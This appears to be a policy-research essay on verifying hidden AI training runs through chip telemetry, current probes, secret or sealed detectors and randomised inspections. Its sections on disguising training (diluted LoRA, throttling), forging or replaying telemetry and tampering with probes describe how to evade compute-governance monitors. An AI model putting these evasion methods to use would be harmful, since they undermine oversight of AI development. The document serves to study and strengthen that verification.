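A detector update that adds another kind of measurement could be harder to anticipate than one that only changes the weights. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to measure a desktop computer's power draw during 49 of their workloads. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the whole machine drew 68–80 watts more than the chip reported for itself. Some disguises raised this gap to 180–230 watts because they kept the computer's main processor busy, which the chip's own counters did not register. The plug could therefore expose an operator who had tuned a disguise only to the chip's telemetry. A meter outside the chip would also help against forged telemetry. Manifund's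 *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes plans for a follow-up project to add physical sensors for that reason.

Updating the detector also makes old readings more useful, because the verifier can score them again with each new version. Nine readings a second come to about 780,000 numbers per chip per day, which is little enough to store. If the verifier kept them, an operator planning a hidden run would need a disguise that also worked against future versions. However, the verifier might learn of the training only months later, after the operator had copied the finished model elsewhere. Each rescoring would also produce new false alarms about past work, which the operator might no longer have the records to explain.

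Hiding the current version could also make the verifier's own task harder. A similar choice arises in *strategic classification*, where, for example, a bank scores loan applicants who change their behaviour or their data to get a better score. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the extra prediction error that comes from hiding a rule designed to withstand such gaming. It gives a condition under which hiding the rule increases error, so the bank does better to publish it. The bank can more easily predict and allow for applicants' responses when they know the rule than when they have to guess it.

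*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines a case closer to publishing and then updating. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones. Hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that is larger when older rules keep more of their influence. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is ten times as high. This is a worst-case result for a decision-maker that learns from its mistakes, whereas a verifier may never find out that it missed a training run. It does not predict detection rates, but it does show that keeping people one version behind can backfire.

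### Why a state might refuse an unseen update

A state that agreed to the first version of a detector after reading it has no assurance about the second. The new version might flag the inference software that the state's companies happen to use, or contain a rule for making false accusations, and the state could find out only after the verifier had retired that version. A state that was secretly training a model would have the same objections, and would also fear that its disguise would stop working. The verifier therefore could not tell from a refusal whether a state was cheating.

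The proposals for flexHEG, the sealed guarantee processor, show how difficult this would be to negotiate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update should take effect only when $k$ of the $n$ parties approve it, so that no single state can impose excessive restrictions. But if a state examined each update before approving it, its operators would know the detector, as the operator in the 6% result did.

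The parties could instead agree in advance on what an update may change. In the original vision for flexHEG, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, the rules limit all future rules, so no update can, for instance, force devices to start reporting private information. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing parameters within an agreed range could require fewer votes than changing the whole system. A treaty could allow the verifier to change the detector's weights, within limits, without showing them to anyone first. However, tight limits would keep the new detector close to the old one, making it easier for an operator to predict.

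A cheating state would benefit from delays in updating the detector. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each flexHEG update a limited lifetime, and point out that all the devices could lock if the parties failed to agree on the next one. They propose letting some fraction of the approvers extend the current version. Extending a training detector would give operators more time to study and defeat a version they might already have read. A state with a hidden training run could keep objecting to the next update and voting to extend the current one.

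*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a state could accept a detector it is never allowed to read, though this is a different kind of detector, which examines a model's inputs and outputs during inference. One country would develop the detector and the other would have to run it. The second country could verify that the detector sends back only a small amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", but could not see how it works or what it decides. A multinational committee could examine whatever the detector flagged.

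Unseen updates to a training detector could work in the same way. This would protect the monitored state from spying and give it some protection against false accusations, provided it trusted the committee. The verifier could also give the state a cryptographic fingerprint of each new version on the day it went into use. When the verifier later published that version, the state could check that the fingerprint matched and recompute any disputed score. This would prevent the verifier from rewriting the detector to justify an earlier accusation. The verifier could still deploy an unfair detector, and the state would have to wait until publication to prove it.

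### The missing experiment

None of the 2026 experiments measures what an operator gains from knowing the detector, because none compares operators who put in the same effort with and without access to the deployed version. Rahman and Tajdari changed the disguises at the same time as the operator's access. Gargiulo and Kulp tested disguises without giving the operator the detector. Kimpson and colleagues assumed an operator who knew everything, but they did not include an uninformed operator for comparison or test an operator who tunes a disguise to the detector.

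A better experiment would take several teams that had no part in building the detector and assign them at random to three groups. The first group would get only a general description of the monitoring, the second a retired version of the detector, and the third the deployed version. Every team would have to train the same model to the same quality, with the same chips and the same amount of time. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much secrecy helps the verifier, and comparing the second and third would show how much updating the detector helps.

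The experiment would have to measure how much evasion slows training as well as how often it is detected. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises reduced training throughput by 28.1% to 69.3% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. An operator without access to the detector doesn't know how much disguise is enough, so it may slow its training far more than necessary. An operator with access could choose the disguise that passes with the least slowdown. Two teams might therefore escape detection equally often while one trained twice as fast, and a comparison of detection rates alone would miss that advantage.

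Rahman and Tajdari call for more white-box rounds to find out whether resistance improves or an operator with access to the detector can always evade it, and how much performance the operator would lose by doing so. They could begin by giving the operator the round-five detector, which caught 43% of disguised LoRA, and letting it try again to evade detection. If detection fell back towards 6%, an update would protect the verifier only until operators obtained the new version. If it stayed much higher, a verifier could more safely publish its detector.

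## What can the verifier keep secret, and how is the secret lost?

A cloud provider monitoring its own customers has the clearest reason to keep its detector secret. Customers have no treaty right to inspect anything, and the provider knows little about most of them, so any details it published to reassure honest customers would also reach the few who want to hide a training run.

### Cloud customers and split runs

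*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers verify who their large customers are, keep records of what those customers run and report large training runs to a regulator. Providers already have much of the data, because they record which hardware each customer rents and for how long in order to bill for it, and they track power use and network traffic to keep their clusters working. A customer can hardly alter the billing records, and Heim and colleagues expect that changing its patterns of power use and traffic would usually slow its work.

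A customer might also split a run among several providers so that each sees only a harmless piece. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in banking, where someone breaks a large transaction into small ones to stay below the amount banks must report. They recommend measuring the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total. A developer can keep its total low at each provider by moving a partly trained model from one to the next, but it still needs a very large number of chips at any one time.

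Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a rule based on this idea. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support the largest training runs, and that these providers report large jobs to a central body under coded customer identifiers. The rule compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. They suggest a total-operations threshold of $10^{24}$, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, so that the pieces of a split run still exceed it. The central body then adds up each customer's suspect jobs and inspects the customer if the combined total or rate is too high.

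None of this has to be secret. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't reduce the operations, speed and bandwidth that training needs. The one exception they concede is training whose separate parts barely communicate. The argument is theoretical and depends on the identity checks, because the rule adds up jobs by customer. Two front companies with one owner would count as two customers unless the providers noticed the connection.

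The public rule also catches many innocent customers. Seferis and Fist want the rate threshold low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three years. For a run of $10^{26}$ operations, that is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{9.5 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 10^{18}\ \text{operations per second},$$

which is the theoretical capacity of about a thousand chips if each can perform $10^{15}$ operations per second. A company that only serves a popular model could easily rent that many. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because so few customers operate at this scale. A provider that wants to trouble fewer of them needs a detector that can tell training from serving, and a customer can try to fool that detector. Rahman and Tajdari warn that if customers can disguise training from each provider, the defence against split runs collapses.

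Secrecy is especially useful against a run split across several providers, because the run has to get past all of them. If five providers each had an independent 30% chance of catching it, at least one would do so 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$). If all five used the same published detector, a disguise that worked at one would probably work at the others. Secret detectors would lose some of this advantage if the providers had fitted them to the same data, because they would tend to miss the same things.

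This secrecy harms customers whom the detector wrongly flags. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. They suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are running, and follow up when the classifier is unsure. A customer could then explain its work before anyone reported it, but would not know which feature of that work had caused the flag.

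### A secret score that has lasted

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used secret formulas for decades to help choose whom to audit. The formulas give every individual income tax return, and the returns of many smaller businesses, a score called the discriminant function, or DIF. *Workload Identification and Survey Procedures* (2023), part of the IRS staff manual, describes the formulas as "confidential and for official use only" and tells staff not to disclose a return's score. Headquarters sets a minimum score for each class of return every year. Under the IRS's *Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026), staff take returns in descending order of score, and a trained examiner or an automated tool then decides which ones to audit. An examiner who selects a return is not allowed to audit it.

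Under the U.S. Code (2021), the IRS need not disclose its standards for selecting returns for audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. Congress added this provision while plaintiffs were suing for the release of government data tapes, according to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A February 2019 IRS email in Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019) advises that the agency can withhold a score even when an opponent in a lawsuit requests it.

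A verifier that examines only what its detector flags will never find out what the detector misses. The IRS therefore audits a random sample of returns, whatever their scores, and uses the results to update its scoring formulas. The random sample took up 354 of the 1,608 staff-years (22%) that revenue agents spent on individual returns in the 2016 fiscal year, according to figures in *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. A compute verifier could similarly choose sites at random for a fuller examination, even where the detector had found nothing. Some of those sites might be using disguises the verifier hadn't thought of, and their recordings would be the examples it most needs for hardening its detector.

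TIGTA's report also shows that outsiders can learn something about a secret detector's quality. The inspector general compared scores with audit results and found that, for most classes of return, the highest scores did not necessarily lead to the largest additional assessments. He recommended that the IRS find out why. The IRS disagreed, replying that its random-sample data supported the formulas. Taxpayers could read both positions without seeing the formulas. However, the inspector general works for the same government as the IRS, and a foreign state would be unlikely to accept a reviewer from the verifier's own side.

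The tax precedent supports using a secret score mainly to decide what to investigate. A high score leads to an audit, in which the examiner uses the taxpayer's records to establish what is owed. A compute verifier that treated the score itself as proof of a violation would be asking for much more trust than the IRS does.

### How the secret gets out

A leak is the simplest way to lose a secret detector. A forest of a few hundred decision trees fits on a memory stick, and the people who build, run and repair the system need access to it. Each cloud provider that adopts the same detector adds more people with access. Some of the largest cloud companies also train their own AI models, so the detector's engineers may work for the same company as the people it is meant to monitor.

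The risk is greater if the detector runs on the operator's premises. Rahman and Tajdari want the hardware to certify which detector weights are running (attestation), so that an operator can't substitute a version that passes everything. Attestation doesn't keep the weights secret, though. For that, the verifier would also have to encrypt them inside protected hardware, or send the readings out and score them elsewhere. Scoring elsewhere is practical with nine readings per chip per second, but it would be much harder with a probe that takes ten million samples a second.

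An operator can also learn something about the detector's threshold from which runs the verifier challenges and which it leaves alone. A state with many data centres collects more of these clues than a customer with one rented cluster. The verifier can make them less informative by waiting before it responds, asking about several runs together, or adding some runs at random. The IRS has a similar protection because it selects returns for many reasons. In fiscal year 2016, revenue agents closed 102,343 audits of individual returns, and only 25,834, about a quarter, came under the DIF strategy. Others came from the random sample or from projects on issues such as offshore accounts and dishonest tax preparers. A taxpayer who receives an audit notice therefore can't conclude that the return had a high score. The same approach would cost a compute verifier money and put honest operators through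 extra checks.

Even without a leak or a challenge, an operator may be able to build a substitute detector from public material. Heim and colleagues point to workload data released by Google and Alibaba, and to an MIT collection covering more than 3,000 jobs. Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for all their workloads, including the disguised ones. Seferis and Fist note that the available datasets do not represent the largest training runs, so a substitute built from them alone would be rough. The operator could improve it with recordings from its own chips.

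A detector's accuracy on other chips depends on the kind of chip it was fitted to. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted a detector to one model of data-centre chip, it was right more than 90% of the time on the other data-centre models. Detectors fitted to one consumer chip were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. A hobbyist with a gaming computer would therefore build a poor substitute for the verifier's secret detector, but an operator suspected of large-scale training already has data-centre chips. Nobody has measured how often a disguise that passes a substitute would also pass the secret detector.

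The IRS formula may have had a substitute too. According to the 2011 blog post *What would you do if you were a statistician*, the statistics professor Amir Aczel reverse-engineered the formula and published his version in a 1995 book. Because the real formula is secret, outsiders can't tell how closely his version matches it.

### Recovering from a leak

Suppose an operator obtains both the detector and the verifier's schedule of checks for the next month. The verifier can draw a new schedule at random in a second, and the operator can't predict it from the old one. If the verifier does this every morning, a stolen schedule is useful for at most one day, even if the verifier never discovers the theft.

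The detector takes longer to replace because the verifier has to find traces of training that the old one did not use. New recordings are a smaller obstacle, since Rahman and Tajdari's whole collection took only about 117 chip-hours. The verifier also has to know that the detector needs replacing. An operator with a stolen copy would set off fewer alarms, and the verifier could easily mistake the drop for better compliance.

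This difference is a reason to compromise by publishing the detector and keeping the measurement schedule secret. The operator then knows the deployed version of the detector, so the secret schedule has to make up for any drop in the detection rate caused by publishing the detector.

### Why announce the odds?

The verifier can keep the schedule secret while announcing how often it will inspect. Game theorists study inspection decisions using models called *inspection games*. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the simplest version, in which an operator decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the operator complies, and the inspector would then rather save the expense. If the inspector stops, the operator cheats, and the inspector has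 a reason to start again. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, so some cheating occurs.

The inspector can do better by committing to announced odds. Suppose that a successful hidden training run is worth 1 to the operator, compared with 0 for complying, and that the operator loses 9 if the inspector catches it. If $P$ is the chance that the inspector catches the run, the expected value of cheating is

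$$(1-P)\times 1 - P\times 9 = 1 - 10P.$$

Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if $P$ is below 10%. An inspector who announces inspection odds that make $P$ equal to 11%, and keeps to them, gives the operator a reason to comply without revealing which days it will inspect. Hiding the odds could weaken deterrence, because an operator who wrongly guessed that $P$ was 5% would cheat.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term *leader* for an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it, and shows that the idea applies naturally to inspection. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the idea to cases where the inspector sometimes raises false alarms. It finds that if the inspector tells the other side its procedures in advance, the other side will comply under reasonable assumptions.

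Announcing the odds of inspection won't deter cheating if the detector is too weak, though. If the verifier has one opportunity to inspect, $P$ is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the detection rate. With a detection rate of 43%, inspecting about 24% of the time raises $P$ above 10%. With a detection rate of 6%, $P$ is only 6% even if inspection is certain, and the operator in the example would still cheat. The calculation also assumes the operator weighs gains against losses. A government that believed its survival depended on a new model might accept a much higher risk.

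Commitment can also be expensive. *Commitment versus Flexibility* observes that a strict, uniform enforcement policy deters polluters but involves too much enforcement, whereas an agency without a fixed policy can match an investigation to the size of a spill. A compute verifier could announce minimum odds of inspection and add inspections when it received a tip. The harder problem would probably be maintaining that minimum after years without a violation, when a finance ministry might see the inspections as a waste of money.

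### Keeping the draw hidden

If the number of inspections is fixed, the operator can count them and know when none remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the other player keeps track of them. If the inspector can commit to its strategy, the other player behaves legally as long as inspections remain. After the last inspection, nothing deters a violation. A verifier can avoid this by deciding at random in each period whether to inspect, regardless of how many inspections it has already made. With a 10% chance in each of 100 periods, it would average ten inspections but might have to pay for sixteen.

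The verifier must also keep the operator from noticing an inspection in time to react. If the operator sees a meter switch on and can pause training within seconds, it loses very little by obeying the rule only while the meter is running. The verifier can prevent this by recording everything in a tamper-proof device and choosing which recordings to open afterwards, when it is too late for the operator to change what it did. The operator would also disclose less, because most of the recordings would stay closed.

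The operator may suspect that the supposedly random draw keeps picking the same company. A standard cryptographic method can reassure it. The verifier picks a secret number and publishes its cryptographic fingerprint. The operator then supplies its own number, and a public formula turns both numbers into the schedule. The verifier can't steer the result, because it committed to its number before seeing the operator's. The verifier's number stays secret until the end of the month, so the operator can't predict the schedule. Once the verifier reveals the number, the operator can check that the inspections followed the draw and the announced odds.

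### What repeated checks can achieve

Repeated checks can make up for a modest detection rate if each one is a fresh chance to catch the operator. Suppose that a hidden run lasts for $n$ windows, that the verifier inspects a random share $q$ of them, and that an inspection flags a training window with probability $d$. Each window then exposes the run with probability $qd$, and the run escapes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-qd)^n$. The chance of a catch is

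$$1-(1-qd)^n.$$

Suppose a run has 100 windows and the verifier inspects about a tenth of them. For $d$, we can use Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates of 43% for an operator with an outdated copy of the detector and 6% for one that knew the version in use. The results are only an illustration, because they may have measured these rates over whole runs instead of windows. The verifier catches the run about 99% of the time with $d = 0.43$ and about 45% of the time with $d = 0.06$.

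False alarms also accumulate. If the detector wrongly flags 3.06% of honest windows, as in Rahman and Tajdari's main test, an honest operator has a 26% chance of at least one flag over the same 100 windows. The verifier could wait for a second flag before acting, with these results:

| What the operator is doing | Chance of at least one flag | Chance of at least two flags |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work, 3.06% of windows flagged | 26% | 4% |
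| Hidden training, 43% of windows flagged | 99% | 93% |
| Hidden training, 6% of windows flagged | 45% | 12% |

At 43% per window, the verifier can wait for two flags and still catch nearly every run while rarely troubling honest operators. At 6%, neither one flag nor two works well as a threshold. A hidden run is less than twice as likely as an honest one to produce a single flag, and requiring two flags misses most of the training.

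All of these figures depend on the windows being independent, and an operator who knows the detector has a strong incentive to prevent that. Suppose the 43% means that the detector always flags 43% of disguises and never flags the rest. If the operator keeps the same disguise throughout the run, the verifier's chance of catching it is only about 43%, however long the run lasts, even though the verifier is almost certain to inspect at least one window. If the operator can test disguises against the deployed detector beforehand, it will choose one that the detector misses, and the chance may fall to almost zero even if random timing hides when the verifier will look.

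False alarms can repeat in the same way. An honest company whose serving software resembles training might be flagged at nearly every inspection while its competitors are never flagged. Waiting for a second flag before acting would not protect that company.

Random timing also adds little where the verifier can measure all the time. Rahman and Tajdari found that reading a chip's counters once a second does not measurably slow its work, so a verifier with that telemetry has no reason to inspect only a tenth of the windows. Inspecting all 100 windows in the example would raise its chance of at least one flag at $d = 0.06$ from 45% to 99.8%. However, it would need a stricter alarm rule, because honest operators would also draw about ten times as many flags.

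Even then, randomness still has a small role. Some of the disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's white-box round depended on knowing when one measurement window ended and the next began. The verifier could prevent this by starting its windows at random times. Overlapping windows would achieve much the same without a secret.

Sampling is more useful when each measurement produces a lot of data or takes a lot of computation. A probe that takes ten million readings a second produces 864 billion a day, so a verifier with thousands of chips to watch would probably have to choose which recordings to keep, or move a few probes from chip to chip. Sampling is also useful for examining training records, because each check may mean repeating part of the operator's computation.

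### Sealed detectors

A verifier can keep its detector secret and still prove that the detector hasn't changed, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete rule before using it. The result is a *sealed detector*, whose contents are fixed even though the operator can't read them.

The verifier has to mix a long random number into the fingerprint. Without the random number, if the only secret were a threshold between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, the operator could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. The verifier must also publish only one fingerprint for each site and period. If it published fifty, it could wait for a dispute and reveal whichever detector supported its accusation.

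The verifier has two ways to show later that it used the sealed version of the detector. It can disclose the detector after retiring it, or keep it secret and supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Here the proof would show that the sealed detector, applied to a particular set of readings, produced the verdict the verifier announced.

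Both methods depend on genuine readings. Even an unaltered detector can produce a false accusation if someone feeds it false data, so the instrument has to sign each reading as it takes it. Rahman and Tajdari call for signed telemetry to stop operators from replacing real readings with those of permitted work, and the same signature would stop a verifier from inventing readings of training. A published fingerprint of the detector could let the verifier confirm that the operator hadn't replaced it with a more lenient one, and let operators confirm that they all faced the same rule.

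Sealing doesn't prevent spying or a remote off-switch, because the fingerprint covers the detector and not the device that runs it. It also can't rule out a detector that was unfair from the start, and it gives the operator only a limited ability to contest an honest mistake. The operator can confirm that the verifier did the calculation correctly, but can't argue that a feature is a poor sign of training without knowing what the features are. The verifier could let the operator submit recordings of its permitted work and return the detector's scores. This would help an honest operator explain a false alarm, but a dishonest one could learn a little more about the detector from each score.

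The operator's exposure to an unfair rule depends on whether the verifier ever has to disclose its sealed detectors. If it must disclose each one a year after it enters service, a hidden rule for making false accusations would eventually be exposed, and the verifier would have to consider that embarrassment before planting one. If the verifier only ever supplies proofs, it can keep a detector secret for as long as the detector is useful, and the operator may never learn what was in it.

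## What changes when the verifier owns the sensor?

If the readings are false, a verifier can reach the wrong verdict whether its detector is public, hidden or sealed. Telemetry passes through software on the operator's machine, and an operator who controls that software can invent readings, or record a permitted job once and replay the recording while the chip trains a model. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that hardening the detector can't fix this, because the detector would be scoring a job that isn't running.

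### What it would take to trust telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware has three protections. The first is a tamper-resistant read path, so the monitoring program reads counter values from a source the operator can't alter. The second is a signature on the readings, using a key built into the hardware. To prevent replays, the verifier can send a new random number with each request and have the chip sign it along with the readings, so an old recording would carry the wrong number. The third is attestation of the monitoring software, in which the hardware certifies which program and which detector weights are running.

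The protections only work together. If the operator can change a counter before the chip signs it, the chip will put a valid signature on a false reading.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed what commercial AI chips could do at the time. Its account suggests that none of the three protections was complete.

| Protection | What it would stop | State in February 2026 |
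|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant read path | Invented readings | Missing: someone with full control of the host machine could reset, forge or suppress the counters |
| Signed readings | Substituted or replayed readings | Partial: NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode offered basic sealing of telemetry, but no guaranteed account of how the chip was used |
| Attested monitoring software | A rigged detector | Partial: several vendors offered attestation, but attackers had repeatedly broken the protected environments behind it |

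Partial protection does little against a state that owns the chips, because the state can open the machines and attack them directly. NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the scope of its confidential-computing mode. Drawing on a workshop of specialists, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such mechanisms needed more research to be robust at scale.

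A cheap external meter can expose some forgeries without any change to the chip. Rahman and Tajdari compared a smart plug's power readings with a chip's own during ordinary work, and found that the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each 1-watt rise in the chip's. Estimates of the plug's reading based on the chip's were typically off by about 38 watts, so a replayed recording would stand out if it differed from the real power draw by much more than that. But the plug can check only one of the nine counters, and the others would still depend on the operator's software.

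### Timing tests without trusted hardware

Monfared and colleagues ask what a verifier could learn if it trusted neither the host machine nor the chip. In their scheme, the verifier sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took to arrive. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer arrives late.

Three of the puzzles test different kinds of computation. One is a search through many random guesses, which the chip can spread over thousands of parallel threads. Another is a long chain of calculations that the chip must do in order. The third uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same specialised circuits as most AI work. On an older NVIDIA T4 chip, the search puzzle took longer to answer when a language model was running at the same time, and a model with 7 billion parameters caused more delay than one with 1.1 billion.

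The fourth test measures memory. The verifier fills much of the chip's memory with random data, then at an unpredictable moment asks for a calculation that needs that data. An operator who has moved the data out to make room for a model has to fetch it from the host machine over a slower connection. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of the verifier's data, fetching it delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which was easy to see in 550 trials. The test detected a 72-billion-parameter model, which was too large to fit in memory alongside the verifier's data.

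The memory test used almost no extra power and barely slowed the chip's normal work, but it ties up most of the memory the operator paid for. The search and sequential puzzles need less memory but noticeably slow legitimate work, because they constantly compete with it.

These tests measure whether a chip is busy or full, not whether it is training. The competing jobs in the experiments were language models doing inference, so a site honestly serving a large model would look much like a site secretly training one. The tests would be more useful where an agreement requires chips to stand idle, but even for that use, Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and measured no false-alarm or detection rates. Their method identifies the model of chip, not the individual chip, so an identical chip elsewhere could answer the puzzles. They accept that possibility, but it would be unacceptable to a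 verifier who wants to know what one particular chip is doing.

### A current probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the operator's software. They fitted the power cables of a single H200 with a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a wire, and recorded its signal for five seconds at a time. Of their 930 ordinary recordings, 510 are of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other activities, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and idling. The AI recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

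The detector sorted these recordings into the three classes with 97% accuracy on models that Gargiulo and Kulp had left out when fitting it. A detector that always answered "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The optimizer update explains much of this result. During the forward and backward passes, the arithmetic circuits are busy with matrix multiplications, so the chip draws a strong and fairly steady current. The update does only a little arithmetic on each parameter, but the chip has to fetch the parameter and its adjustment from memory and write the new value back. The arithmetic circuits are idle for much of that time, and the current dips until the next forward pass begins. Inference has no update, so it has no dip of this kind. The dips are slow by electrical standards. Nearly all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of training differ most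 clearly below 200.

The experiment covered a narrower range of permitted work than a real site runs. Its inference recordings contain only prefill, the part of inference that most resembles training, so the test was demanding in that respect. But a commercial service mixes prefill and decode for many users at once, so its false-alarm rate could be quite different. This problem also matters for Kimpson's signature check. His recordings came from an H200 at the same company, Amodo Design, so the two studies together provide little evidence about other chips.

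Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. If a training step takes longer than five seconds, some recordings would miss the update, so the verifier would need longer recordings.

### Disguising the current

The 680 disguised recordings cover four kinds of disguise, each on all 17 models. The detection rates below are per five-second recording. Gargiulo and Kulp obtained the ranges, which are 95% intervals, by resampling the models. They measured throughput loss on only four models.

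| Disguise | Detector fitted only to undisguised work | Hardened detector, this disguise held out | Hardened detector, AI model held out | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimizer update into small pieces | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.1–55.8% |
| Throttling the training | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39.1–41.7% |
| Diluting full training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48.1–56.2% |
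| Diluting LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 33.8–69.3% |
| Diluted LoRA, after an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 33.8–69.3% |

Diluted LoRA was the only disguise that often escaped the hardened detector. Its update takes up about 1% of a recording, or some 50 milliseconds, and the forest computes its features over the whole five seconds, so such a short event barely changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the event itself. It measures the depth of the deepest dip,

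$$D = 1-\frac{\text{lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal}}{\text{median of the signal}},$$

and flags the recording if $D$ passes a threshold and the dip consists mainly of low frequencies. The frequency condition is there because an idle chip also goes quiet, but with more high-frequency noise. Diluted LoRA recordings typically had a $D$ of about 0.68, well above the threshold of 0.32 in the held-out test.

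The 98% figure is weaker evidence than the others in its column. The forest had no examples of diluted LoRA, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to catch it, so only half of the detector was tested on an unfamiliar disguise. They set the rule's threshold using only undisguised recordings, which makes the result more credible. They chose a threshold at which the rule would not flag any permitted recording in their collection, but the rule added false alarms when they calibrated it on some recordings and tested it on others. They did not test the detector against an operator who knew the rule and tried to make the dip shallower.

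The rule depends on a fast sensor. Rahman and Tajdari's detector could not have used it, because counters read once a second would usually miss a 50-millisecond dip.

The throughput losses are measured in training tokens per second, relative to ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. A loss of 28.1% makes a run take about 1.4 times as long, and a loss of 69.3% about 3.3 times as long. For diluted LoRA, this comparison understates how much hiding slows training, because undisguised LoRA is normally much faster than full fine-tuning. An operator who wanted full fine-tuning but used diluted LoRA would also have to accept changing far fewer parameters. Tokens per second don't measure how good the finished model is, so the extra compute needed to reach the same result is unknown.

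### Where the operator's effort goes

An operator needs control of the host machine to forge telemetry, but can do so without slowing training much. Once the verifier owns the sensor, false numbers from the host no longer help, and the operator has to use more expensive or riskier methods.

The party being monitored could change its workload to avoid detection, as in Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises. It would need to know roughly what the detector is designed to detect, and it would lose throughput throughout the run.

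An operator who tampered with the probe, the recorder or the connection between them could still train at full speed, but would need time alone with the equipment and would have to avoid leaving marks that an inspector could find. The operator could also alter the power supply so that the current in the cable no longer follows the current in the chip. This would take electrical expertise and extra hardware at every monitored chip, and inspectors could look for that hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only reshaped work, so their detection rates assume that neither the instrument nor the power supply has been altered.

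Their probe also misses any current that reaches the card by a route other than the auxiliary power cables it encloses. It does not register changes slower than 34 cycles per second, so it cannot measure the chip's steady power draw or total energy use.

Using several kinds of sensor would make tampering harder because their readings would have to agree. Rahman's plans for a follow-up study, posted on Manifund, include magnetic sensors, microphones, temperature sensors and a thermal camera as well as a current coil. The verifier could also keep the telemetry and compare it with the probe's readings. Replayed telemetry would then have to match the current the chip was drawing.

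### The price of custody

The sensors are cheap. Rahman budgets $150 for a Rogowski coil and $5 for each magnetic sensor, so one coil for each of 10,000 chips would cost about $1.5 million, before recorders and installation. Keeping control of the equipment costs more. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need physical access to the monitored hardware and probably a continuous presence on site, along with safeguards that prove nobody has altered the readings.

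For a domestic regulator, owning the sensor would resemble other forms of industrial inspection. A rival state would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most sensitive buildings and let them attach equipment to the chips. A meter on a building's power supply would require much less access, but it would measure only the combined power of thousands of chips.

Custody also creates a problem when equipment fails. If a probe stops recording for an hour, the verifier can't tell a loose connection from a deliberate interruption unless someone inspects the probe. Treating every gap as suspicious would punish honest operators for ordinary faults, but excusing gaps freely would let operators train during them.

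### What a probe reveals about the operator's model

How much a fast probe could expose depends on whether the secret is the model's architecture, its weights or its users' data.

Architecture is the easiest information to recover. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed the structure of neural networks, including the type and size of their layers, using a $3 magnetic sensor placed within a few millimetres of a chip's power cable. The signal depended on the kind of operation the chip performed, not on the numbers it processed. This is reassuring for the weights, but it still puts an operator at risk if the design is a trade secret. The attack worked best when the attacker had the same kind of chip to practise on, as a verifier probably would.

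Slower readings can leak architecture too. *DeepTheft* (2023) recovered the architectures of large models from the power readings of ordinary processors, taken only 1,000 times a second. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used a chip's own power and temperature readings, taken seven times a second for two minutes, to identify which of four families a language model belonged to with 89% average accuracy. Within two of the families, it distinguished the tested variants every time. A rival state's task would be harder, because *Energon* chose from a short list of known models with at most about 3 billion parameters. Seven readings a second would reveal much less about an unfamiliar design.

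Telemetry is therefore less private than Rahman and Tajdari suggest, because it can reveal something about a model's structure. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the leak, NVIDIA replied that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. That advice conflicts with Rahman and Tajdari's design, because confidential computing is the existing mode that comes closest to protecting telemetry from forgery.

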